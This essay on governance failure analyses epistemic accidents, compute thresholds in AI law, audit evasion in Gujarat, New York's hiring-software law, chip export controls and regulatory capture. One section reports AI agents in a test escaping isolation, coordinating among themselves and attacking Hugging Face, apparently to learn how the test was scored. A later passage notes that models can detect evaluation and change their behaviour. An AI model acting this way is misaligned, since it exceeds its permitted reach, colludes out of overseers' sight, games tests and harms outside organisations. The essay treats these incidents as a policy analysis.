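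Engineers already knew that the skin of some early 737s could crack, but they believed the cracks grew slowly enough for routine inspections to catch them. In case inspections failed, the builders had divided the skin into ten-inch panels with straps around them. The straps were meant to turn a spreading crack aside, so that one panel would flap open and let the air out in a controlled way. The design also allowed for a forty-inch tear across two panels, because the engineers expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade. But nobody had studied how the aluminium would fatigue under the combination of faulty bonding, rivet pattern and salt air. The tests for the regulator also left out this combination, so they could not expose the mistake.

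An obvious objection is that someone always gave a warning. Barry Turner, a British sociologist who studied disasters in the 1970s, found that each one had followed a series of ignored warnings, and that acting on them would have prevented it. The Aloha accident seems to fit this pattern. The cracking was already known, and the investigators called the airline's maintenance "deficient". The airline replied that it had met every federal requirement and that its practice was not unusual.

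Downer replies that maintenance always looks messier up close than on paper, and he considers it significant that the airline faced few or no penalties. He also points to the problem of hindsight. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had noticed that seals in its booster rockets were not behaving as predicted. But complex machines depart from predictions in countless small ways, so he thinks the engineers could not have known in advance that this departure was the one that mattered. Downer admits that any single example of an epistemic accident can be disputed, but he says his general argument doesn't depend on the examples.

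That seems right as a general argument, but it is less helpful to an investigator. It proves that such accidents exist without showing how to recognise one, and a negligent designer can claim the same excuse as a careful one. The important question is whether a warning was specific enough to act on. Before flight 243, people had responded to the general warning that these fuselages cracked by inspecting them, but they had no reason to doubt the straps. The officials who kept the lifeboat scale had a specific warning, with numbers, from their own department.

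A judgement of risk that was reasonable at first can also become unreasonable later. Downer suggests that Fukushima was at least partly an epistemic accident, because its flood defences matched the best seismology available when engineers designed the plant. He concedes in a note that this claim weakens if operators should keep up with the science. After TEPCO and its regulator were warned in 2006, it was no longer reasonable to believe that the defences were adequate.

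### Tonnage and training computation

Besides stopping too early, the lifeboat scale was based on a ship's tonnage rather than the number of people aboard. Mersey repeatedly asked Howell why the committee had chosen tonnage, and struggled to get an answer he could follow. The committee had thought it impracticable to fit an emigrant ship with boats for everyone, so it had used the ship's size instead. Cargo ships carried few people and had to have enough boats on each side for all of them. Mersey observed that a man was safer on a cargo ship as far as lifeboats were concerned. The scale's designers had therefore knowingly accepted some of the shortage, but nobody had accepted a shortage like the one that existed by 1912.

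Laws on AI have a similar problem. Lawmakers want to single out the models that could do serious harm, but they can't measure a model's potential for harm before it exists. Several laws therefore use the amount of computation that goes into training a model as a proxy.

A *floating-point operation* is one arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, in the format computers use for numbers with a decimal point. A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs text through the model in tokens, each a word or part of one. For every token, it does about two operations per parameter to predict what comes next and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training therefore takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters,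 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the US government about training runs that took more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. Training Llama 3.1 took more operations than the EU threshold but fewer than the US one.

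Neither text explains its number, but the dates suggest the reasoning. In late 2023, outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about 2 × 10²⁵. The European threshold was just below that estimate, so it would cover the strongest models already on the market. The American threshold was about five times the estimate and would cover the next generation but not existing products. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, so its drafters evidently knew that the same amount of computation could produce very different dangers.

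Both lines are based on the assumptions that more training makes a model more capable and that a more capable model is more dangerous. There was good evidence for the first assumption. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's errors in predicting text fell smoothly as the computation spent on training rose. Computation is also convenient for a regulator because a developer can calculate it in advance and only a few wealthy companies can afford enough to come near the line.

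*Distillation* weakens the link between the computation used to train a model and what the model can do. A developer has a strong model, the teacher, write out many worked answers, then trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate them. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek compared two copies of a model with 32 billion parameters. The copy trained by trial and error on problems with checkable answers scored 47 per cent on a hard mathematics competition, while the copy trained on the teacher's answers scored 72.6 per cent. The student got much of its ability from computation already used to train the teacher. The AI Act counts the computation used to generate the answers as part of the student's training, but this is small compared with the computation used to make the teacher. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this problem by separately covering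 models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

The teacher itself shows a problem with the European threshold. Its base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the same formula makes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Yet DeepSeek reported that the finished system reasoned about as well as OpenAI's best at the time.

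Computation spent when people use a model also weakens the link between training computation and capability. Since late 2024 developers have sold models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and these do better on hard problems when they reason for longer. Users can run many copies at once, too. None of this computation counts towards a training threshold, so a model below the threshold can, with enough computation at the time of use, match a model above it that answers immediately. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such figures, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had even used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train the weaker GPT-4.5.

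As of October 2026, the European threshold appears to be unchanged at 10²⁵. The duties attached to it have applied since August 2025, and the Commission can adjust the threshold or designate a model that falls below it. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025. California adopted the order's threshold of 10²⁶ in a state law later that year and added a test of the developer's revenue for the heavier duties.

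So far this flaw in the rule is not a governance failure in the sense used here, because no known disaster has come from a model that fell below a threshold. The thresholds still identify most of the companies that build the most powerful systems. They are least reliable for small models with abilities taken from other models, and lowering them to cover those models would also cover many harmless ones. Lifeboat rules based on tonnage had the same defect. Extending the table to larger ships would have put more boats on the *Titanic*, but two ships of equal tonnage could still have carried very different numbers of people.

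### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, an assumption about how AI systems would behave proved wrong when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models for other developers. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, and the test measured how well they could attack other computers. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July and published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the same month. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the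 test's scoring worked, more than to steal the answers.

Anthropic, too, disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

Both companies relied on much the same safeguard: letting a model practise attacks only where it could not reach anything real. In Anthropic's case the safeguard seems to have been sound, but the people who set up the tests applied it badly. If they had set them up as intended, the models would have had nothing real to attack. This is closer to the honest failures of implementation described earlier than to misjudgement. It isn't evasion or capture either, because there is no sign that anyone gained from the error or meant to get round the rule. Still, the errors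 went back months and involved several models. If mistakes in the settings are common, a safeguard that depends on nobody making them is a poor one, and to that extent its designers misjudged their own staff.

OpenAI's case looks more like misjudgement. Its test relied on the agents staying apart and trying to score well by doing the task. METR's account suggests that both expectations were wrong.

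That diagnosis depends on how the rule is defined. If the rule was to keep the agents away from real systems, OpenAI broke it, and full compliance would have prevented the attack. If the rule was to run the agents in this particular enclosure, OpenAI may have complied fully, and the enclosure was inadequate. Similarly, if Lowbank's law had required owners to keep the river out, rather than to build flood walls to three metres, even the owners who built to that height would have broken it. Full compliance with a rule that demands a good outcome always prevents the harm, so the full-compliance test is informative only when applied to the precautions that people were actually told to take. On that reading, OpenAI's precautions were too weak for the agents they had to contain.

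The agents got round the rule, but this was not evasion, because the safeguard was aimed at the company. The agents were the hazard, as the river was in Lowbank, although unlike a river they looked for gaps in the safeguard.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that much existing regulation makes the same kind of error. It holds a firm responsible on the assumption that its staff can foresee and control the risks of what they do. The user of an AI agent sets the goal but lets the agent choose how to reach it, so the agent's actions may be hard to predict and control. They add that knowledge is scattered among the developer, the companies that adapt the model and the firm that uses it, and they want regulation to cover all of them. Microsoft, which sells such systems, funded the research, although extending responsibility to suppliers would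 hardly benefit it. The summer's incidents support the point about control more than the point about scattered knowledge. OpenAI had built the agents and was running the test itself, so no supplier was responsible for what it did not know.

It is also hard to call the Hugging Face attack an epistemic accident. Writers on AI risk had for years discussed systems escaping from a secure laboratory. That was a general warning, like the knowledge that 737 skins could crack, and OpenAI had acted on it by trying to isolate the agents. It is harder to say whether anyone had a specific reason to doubt that the isolation would hold against hundreds of agents working together. By the standard applied to flight 243, how much blame the designers deserve depends on the answer.

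## Evasion: rules ignored, cheated or met only in the letter

People and companies look for gaps in safeguards just as OpenAI's agents did, usually because obeying a rule costs money. In an *open breach*, the target of a rule ignores it and doesn't hide this. In a *concealed breach*, the target breaks the rule and hides it. In *letter compliance*, the target does what the rule literally requires but defeats its purpose.

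The Millbridge builder concealed his breach by writing "five" on the form after stopping the wall at two metres. If he had written "two" and challenged the council to act, the breach would have been open. He could have complied with only the letter of a rule that required the wall to measure five metres from foot to top by starting it at the bottom of a three-metre trench. The inspector would then measure five metres, although only two of them stood above the ground.

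Each form of evasion calls for a different response. The council needs the power and the will to punish an open breach, but it must first discover a concealed one. To deal with the trench, it needs a better rule, or a court willing to read the old rule by its purpose. Under the full-compliance test, the fault lies in the rule, because the builder obeyed it as written and the town flooded anyway. The test correctly identifies what needs repair, but it doesn't account for the fact that he dug the trench to get round the rule.

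Stopping right at a limit is not in itself evasion. A factory that cleans its waste water until it is just within the legal limit has done what the limit was meant to make it do.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on concealed breaches comes from an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that government inspections were not controlling pollution, and ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor was to visit each plant three times a year, measure emissions from its chimneys and waste pipes, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

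The regulator came to believe that plants used auditors who were willing to file false reports. Prices also suggested this. Auditors and plants told researchers that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, while a thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that came under this part of the audit rule. They randomly put about half in a treatment group and left the rest under the old system. For the treatment plants they changed several things:

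- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so that it could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, whatever they reported.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, at the same sampling points. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
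- In the second year an auditor's pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. The auditors' readings there were 29 percentage points more likely than the colleges' to show a pollutant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just inside the limit. The new arrangement reduced the gap by 23 points.

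The median gap between an audit and its backcheck was 36 days in this comparison, and a plant's pollution can change in that time. But chance changes would raise readings as often as lower them, and the auditors' errors favoured the plants. Fifteen auditors worked in both groups in the second year, and the improvement also appears when the researchers compare the same auditors under the two systems, so the difference was not simply between honest and crooked auditors.

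The plants then polluted less. A separate survey in 2011 measured pollution in both groups, and the 2013 published version of the study reports an average fall of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest water polluters, which were the most likely to face costly penalties from the regulator.

This experiment comes close to testing the second extreme directly, because it observed the effect of better compliance. Both groups of plants had the same pollution limits. Only the conditions of enforcement differed, and plants were assigned to them at random. In the invented valley's table, the experiment moved plants along the top row towards full compliance without changing the rule. Pollution fell, so poor compliance had caused at least that much of it.

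The experiment can't show how much more pollution full compliance would have prevented, or whether the limits were strict enough to protect health. It also changed several things at once, including the price of an audit. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have worked, since an auditor could have kept the extra money and still invented the readings. They do find that the accuracy bonus had a separate effect.

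In their explanation, a plant chooses the cheapest of three options: cleaning up, reporting truthfully and paying the fine, or buying a false report. An auditor who lies risks losing future business if the regulator finds out, but also gains business by becoming known as lenient. Let *V* be the value of a lenient auditor's future business, Δ*V* the part of it that comes from being lenient, and *q* the chance that the regulator discovers a lie and strikes the auditor off. A false report then costs the plant *qV* − Δ*V* more than an honest one.

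Suppose *V* is 100,000 rupees, Δ*V* is 10,000 and the fine is 30,000. If the regulator catches one lie in twenty, the extra cost of a false report is 5,000 − 10,000, or minus 5,000. The false report is cheaper than the true one, so no plant has a reason to clean up. If the regulator catches half the lies, the extra cost is 40,000, which is more than the fine. Plants that can clean up for less than 30,000 do so, and the others report truthfully and pay the fine. Better checking therefore turns some concealed breaches into compliance and the rest into breaches the regulator can see.

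The regulator issued guidelines in 2015 that required auditors to be assigned at random, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The four economists belong to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run experiments of this kind.

### New York's hiring algorithms

Some plants in Gujarat submitted no audit, and usually argued that the rule didn't cover them. A New York City law on hiring software makes that argument much easier.

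Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check it for racial and gender bias every year, post the results publicly, and tell applicants about the tool. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for these audits and notices a few months later, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a keen applicant might. Of the 391 employers they checked, only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice.

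An employer with no posted audit may be breaking the law, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may not use this kind of software. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and only one will be covered, depending on how each describes its own decisions. Each employer judges for itself whether it is covered, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that judgement. As a result, outsiders can count the employers who comply but not the ones who don't, a situation the study calls *null compliance*. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York, so in that case the law arguably worked.

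There are also signs of concealment. The audits report impact ratios, which divide the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it.

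Keeping quiet carries the smaller financial risk. *Null Compliance* estimates that the city's fines could reach at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in a much larger discrimination case. Enforcement also depended on complaints, and an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her can't complain about it.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's agency had trouble spotting breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post their audits, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, a less reliable source, reports that the agency found one problem among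 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches in the same group. The city has since given the agency more money and staff, and its new commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early priority, according to *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm WilmerHale.

More inspectors will help only up to a point, because the law requires employers to measure bias but not to reduce it. Applicants were supposed to read the audits and avoid unfair employers, but trained students struggled to find the documents, and none of the audits explained its figures well enough to guide an applicant. Illinois requires more than disclosure. Since January 2026, an employer there violates civil rights law if its AI has a discriminatory effect, as National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains.

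Local Law 144 therefore does badly on both axes. In fairness to its drafters, rules often leave people to determine whether they are covered, and the city has no power over software developers based elsewhere. Nobody knows how many employers should have posted an audit, so nobody can calculate how much of the failure is due to employers and how much to the law.

### Chips just under the limit

The American controls on selling AI chips to China led to both compliance in letter only and hidden violations. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the most powerful chips, aiming to slow China's development of advanced and military AI. A chip needed a licence if it met two thresholds. The first was a computing power score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles.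 The second was a communication speed of 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together.

Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI, performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its score under the rule was 312 × 16, or 4,992, and it communicated at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but communicated at only 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later modified its next chip in the same way to make the H800, which had more than three times the rule's threshold for computing power but was legal because its connections were slow enough. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train the base model behind R1.

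Whether this was evasion depends on what the threshold was for. Nvidia said, correctly, that the A800 met the government's clear test. If the Commerce Department had wanted China to have fast chips with slow connections, Nvidia did what it asked. But in October 2023 the department dropped the communication test, so that computing power alone could make a chip subject to control, which suggests it had wanted something else. It also added a measure of computing power per square millimetre, so that nobody could get round the limit by selling several smaller chips. That December, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a threshold to enable AI, she would control it "the very next day".

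Nvidia still designed another chip, the H20, which scored 2,368, just under a threshold of 2,400 in the revised rule. The rule didn't count memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a finished model, and the H20's memory was faster than that of the H100, Nvidia's best chip when the controls began. The government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to let sales resume in return for a share of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case for chips up to about the level of the H200, which has over three times the computing power of the original threshold. The conditions included a cap on volume. Sales that the government knowingly licenses aren't evasion, even if critics think them unwise.

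Smuggling is evasion by any definition. Middlemen buy export-controlled chips through companies in other countries, declare them as something else, and send them on to China. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because smugglers hide their sales, and an argument that needs a precise figure shouldn't rely heavily on the median.

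The trade in diverted chips clearly exists. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a guilty plea in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, in which workers had relabelled the goods with the name of a made-up company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in May that there was no evidence of chips being diverted.

The full-compliance test gives different results for the H800 and the smuggled H100. Everyone who sold an H800 before October 2023 obeyed the rule, so only a new rule could stop those sales. Stopping smugglers, who were already breaking the rule, takes inspection. At the time of Grunewald and Fist's report, the Commerce Department had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. The two problems are probably connected, because a Chinese company that could buy an H800 legally had less reason to pay a smuggler.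 The 2023 revision ended those legal sales.

### Promises that the companies wrote themselves

AI companies have also made public promises that no law requires them to keep. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, describes voluntary commitments as the mechanism that actually governs the most capable AI systems, so it matters whether companies keep them.

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, and nine more companies had joined by the following summer. The commitments included outside testing of models before release and protecting the weights, or parameters, of unreleased models from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed scoring scheme to rate all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83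 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting weights was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero on it.

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company might guard its weights well and say little about it, because describing its security would help attackers. This is another case of null compliance, but while employers in New York could say that the law didn't cover them, these companies had signed up by name and could have disclosed something that outsiders could check.

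At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company was to set out which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would avoid them. Four more companies joined later. METR counted twelve companies that had published frameworks by the end of 2025. One of them, xAI, had only a draft ready for Paris and did not finish it until August.

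It is easy to verify that a company has published a framework, but a vague framework meets that promise as well as a good one. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. The criteria go beyond what the companies promised in Seoul, so a score of 8 per cent doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. But it does suggest that a company can publish a framework on time without giving outsiders much to hold it to.

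Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had called the first release experimental, so in its view the report was not yet due. An employer in New York does something similar when it decides that its software isn't quite a "decision tool", though either company may sincerely believe its own description.

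How much of this is evasion depends on why the gaps exist. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (2012), Crilly, Zollo and Hansen studied 17 multinational corporations that had adopted social responsibility policies, though some hardly carried them out. The study drew on 359 interviews with executives and with outsiders such as campaign groups and regulators. Where outsiders couldn't see inside a firm, managers who neglected a policy tended to do so deliberately. Where outsiders wanted incompatible things, the neglect was more often unplanned, because managers in different parts of the firm read the demands differently and improvised. This suggests that deliberate neglect at AI companies is most likely in the security of model weights, since outsiders can see so little of it. That is only a guess, because the study covered social responsibility policies some twenty years ago.

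### Is evasion only misjudgement?

In each of these cases someone can say that the designers should have known better. The High Court let polluters choose their own auditors, New York let employers decide whether they were covered, and Washington drew a line that an engineer could step under within weeks. This suggests an argument that would abolish the distinction between evasion and misjudgement:

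1. People who gain by evading a rule will predictably evade it if they can do so cheaply.
2. A competent designer foresees what is predictable and allows for it.
3. So if a rule fails because people evaded it, its designer misjudged them, and the rule was badly designed.

The Gujarat model makes the opening premise look very strong. When the chance of detection is close to zero, we can predict that a plant will buy a false report without knowing anything about the character of the people who run it. The argument also encourages officials to ask whether anyone was checking the readings before they blame cheating. Blaming cheating is comfortable for them, and it can hide years in which nobody checked a single reading.

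But designers often expect some evasion and guard against it, and their safeguards still fail. The audit system that the High Court and the regulator worked out limited each audit team to fifteen plants a year, barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and threatened to strike off auditors who filed false reports. It did not change who chose and paid the auditor, and in that it followed normal practice around the world. American law had long banned software that switches off a car's pollution controls outside the laboratory, and makers of diesel truck engines had paid a large settlement over such software in 1998. Volkswagen installed it anyway, and until 2015 its diesel cars detected the official test and ran cleanly only while it lasted. Recent AI models can also detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, as Rost notes, although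 in their case the model itself adapts, whatever its maker intended.

A defender of the argument can fairly reply that these designers still misjudged something. The court underestimated what a paying client can get from an auditor, and the car regulators relied too much on a test that a computer could recognise. In both cases a better check was affordable. Randomly assigning auditors in Gujarat cost 45,000 rupees per audit, plus backchecks, compared with the roughly 24,000 that plants were paying. Researchers exposed the Volkswagen cars by driving them on ordinary roads with measuring equipment. When easy and foreseeable evasion defeats a rule, the people who designed the rule and those who evaded it share the blame.

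The reply works less well when nobody could have foreseen the trick. Suppose the Millbridge builder invents a mortar that passes every known test and crumbles after three winters. The council tested the mortar because it knew that builders sometimes cheat, but it couldn't test for a substance that didn't exist yet. Saying that it misjudged the builder blames it for not knowing the unknowable, which the comparison with the "best rule then knowable" was meant to rule out. The council would no longer have this excuse if a second wall were built with the same mortar, and the Commerce Department could hardly have been surprised by the H20 after the A800.

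The hardest case for the argument is evasion that designers foresee but find too expensive to prevent. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a society should stop paying for enforcement when the next arrest or inspection would cost more than the harm it prevents, which leaves some offences in place. In the valley, full compliance with the present rule would prevent two floods a century. If each flood does 10 million in damage and inspecting every wall properly would cost 50 million, a sensible council leaves some walls uninspected and accepts the small amount of cheating it expects. The council has judged both the flood risk and the builders correctly, so premise 2 holds, but the conclusion is still false.

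This raises the question of whether the council accepted those two floods, since a knowingly accepted risk does not count as a governance failure. The council accepted a limit on what it would spend on inspectors. It did not agree to a two-metre wall, and the builder who put one up still owes the town three metres of stone. Similarly, a householder who doesn't fit bars to the windows has not given the silver to a burglar. So when the river comes over the wall, the mechanism has failed because the builder broke it, even if nobody on the council should have acted differently.

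One could instead define the mechanism to include its own enforcement, so that any rule with too few inspectors counts as a bad rule. This definition is sensible for someone drafting a new law. But the council would still need to distinguish a rule that requires too little from one that is poorly enforced, so that it knows whether to raise the required height or send someone to measure the wall.

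## Capture: rule-makers and enforcers who serve the industry they oversee

Sending an inspector to measure the wall won't help if the builder has already won the inspector over. A builder who captures the inspector, or the council that writes the rule, no longer needs to evade the rule. People often allege capture after a disaster but seldom prove it. The theory behind the suspicion is strong, though, and it starts with a puzzle about democracy.

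### Why a small group can beat a large one

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. Many people assumed that governments regulate to protect the public and that any favours to business are a side effect or a lapse.

Stigler began by observing that only a government can lawfully take people's money through taxes or forbid them to trade. An industry can use those powers to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. He expected most industries to prefer protection from competitors over subsidies, because subsidies would attract new firms that claimed a share. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

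Such favours cost the public more than the industry gains, and the public has far more votes. Stigler's example was the limit on oil imports, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. He thought voters would reject it if they understood it and could vote on it directly. But the cost was spread over a little more than 200 million people, at roughly $25 each. Few people will study oil policy to save $25 a year, while an oil company with millions at stake will hire someone to do it full-time.

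Voters also can't decide on oil imports separately, because they choose a representative every few years on dozens of questions at once. A representative who refuses ten industries their favours makes ten organised enemies, who will back a more obliging successor, while the people who gained from the refusals barely notice. Stigler wrote that a party needs votes and resources to survive, and the industries can provide both. The resources include campaign contributions, help with fund-raising and jobs for party workers.

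An industry profits from capture when lenient rules save it more than it spends to obtain them. Suppose that the valley's builders work for a fixed price, and that a required wall height of three metres instead of five would save them 2 million in stone. A campaign to persuade the council would cost 200,000. The lower walls would cost each of the valley's 100,000 residents 40 in flood damage, or 4 million altogether. The residents would lose twice what the builders save, but no resident would run a campaign to save 40.

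Builders are also more likely to fund the campaign when there are few of them. With four of equal size, each gains 500,000 and would pay for the whole campaign alone. With forty, each gains only 50,000 and would rather let the others pay, so they need an association that can make its members contribute. Stigler conjectured for this reason that industries with a few large firms can put more into such campaigns. An organised group of residents would raise *C*, because the builders would have to outspend them.

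This condition shows who has a motive, but Stigler's own evidence that industries act on it was mixed. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of lorries, which competed with the railways. He found looser limits where farms had many lorries, where longer rail journeys made lorries less of a threat, and where the roads were better. A government protecting its highways would also set looser limits where the roads were better. Protecting highways does not as easily explain why Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds on a lorry that served one railway station but only 7,000 pounds on a lorry that served two or more, and so competed with the trains. Stigler also compared when states began to license eleven occupations, from barbers to dentists. He expected large and urban occupations to win licences first, but admitted that the results were "not robust".

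### Winning over the inspector or the council

If the Millbridge builder bribes the inspector, he captures the enforcement of a good rule, which is the second extreme. Suppose instead that the builders win over the council, and it cuts the requirement from five metres to three. Everyone builds to three metres, an honest inspector checks every stretch, and the river rises to four. By the full-compliance test, the fault is in the rule, as it was in Lowbank. But Lowbank's engineers were wrong about the river, while these councillors may have known exactly how high it could rise. The case lies between misjudgement and the second extreme, because the councillors may not have made a mistake and the rule failed even though everyone followed it. Neither inspectors nor better river readings would fix the problem.

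Scholars have used "capture" for the capture of both rule-makers and enforcers. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, note that the earliest writers worried about agencies, while Stigler's classic examples were mostly laws passed by legislatures. The two kinds are hard to separate in practice because agencies often write detailed rules under a broad law and then enforce them. If Japan's power companies got their regulator to excuse them from considering a station blackout, they captured the writing of a rule on blackouts, but also the enforcement of the regulator's general duty to keep plants safe. An investigator who diagnoses capture therefore has to say which kind they mean.

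Industries also want different things from the officials they capture. Stigler mostly had in mind firms that want more regulation to keep out rivals. Carpenter and Moss call this "entry-barrier capture". They use "corrosive capture" for the opposite case, where firms get officials to weaken a rule or stop applying it. They think most of the plausible cases in recent decades are corrosive.

When large firms ask for regulation, they may be acting in good faith or trying to hold back smaller competitors. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large American textile firms stopped seeking changes to the limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply. He presumed that they now valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also last because the public supports it, or because American law is hard to change. Judging a firm's request requires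 working out what the rule would cost the firm and its rivals, and whether it would reduce the danger.

### What would prove it

Stigler recommended inferring the purpose of a regulation from its effects. If the railways gain from a rule, that suggests the rule exists to benefit them. Carpenter and Moss quote another economist, Roger Noll, who warned that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them, along with an organisation that represents them. If every possible outcome would confirm a charge of capture, the charge can't be tested.

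They therefore ask for three things from anyone who claims that an industry has captured a regulation:

- a statement of what the public interest is in this case, definite enough that someone could show it to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action by the industry, with the intent to produce the shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

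By this standard, agreement between a regulator and an industry is weak evidence of capture. In 1927 the new Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers attributed the decision to established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a closer study found no evidence of improper pressure. Listeners and radio manufacturers also supported the decision, so the stations had little need to apply pressure.

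Scholars have also given colourful documents too much weight as evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. He wrote that the older such a commission got, the more it would take the "railroad view of things". Generations of writers have quoted the letter as proof that the railways captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only what one man with a stake in the matter expected.

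Officials also have an honest reason to listen to industry, because companies know things that nobody else does. Moss and Carpenter summarise an argument by the political scientist Nolan McCarty that a regulator of a very complex industry may have to rely on the companies for information. Its decisions may then seem to favour them even when it is pursuing the public interest. McCarty argues that this can still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. Such a regulator can end up relying on facts the companies have selected, or come to share their outlook, but neither proves that the companies intended it.

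Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard will miss some real cases. Intent is especially hard to prove, because companies rarely publish their reasons for wanting a weaker rule. The Japanese parliament's commission on Fukushima found the papers on station blackout only because it had the legal power to demand them. Failing to prove capture is therefore far from disproving it, particularly where nobody with such powers has looked. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the nearest thing to a proven American case, but even there the evidence of what the airlines did and intended falls short.

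### How much damage capture does

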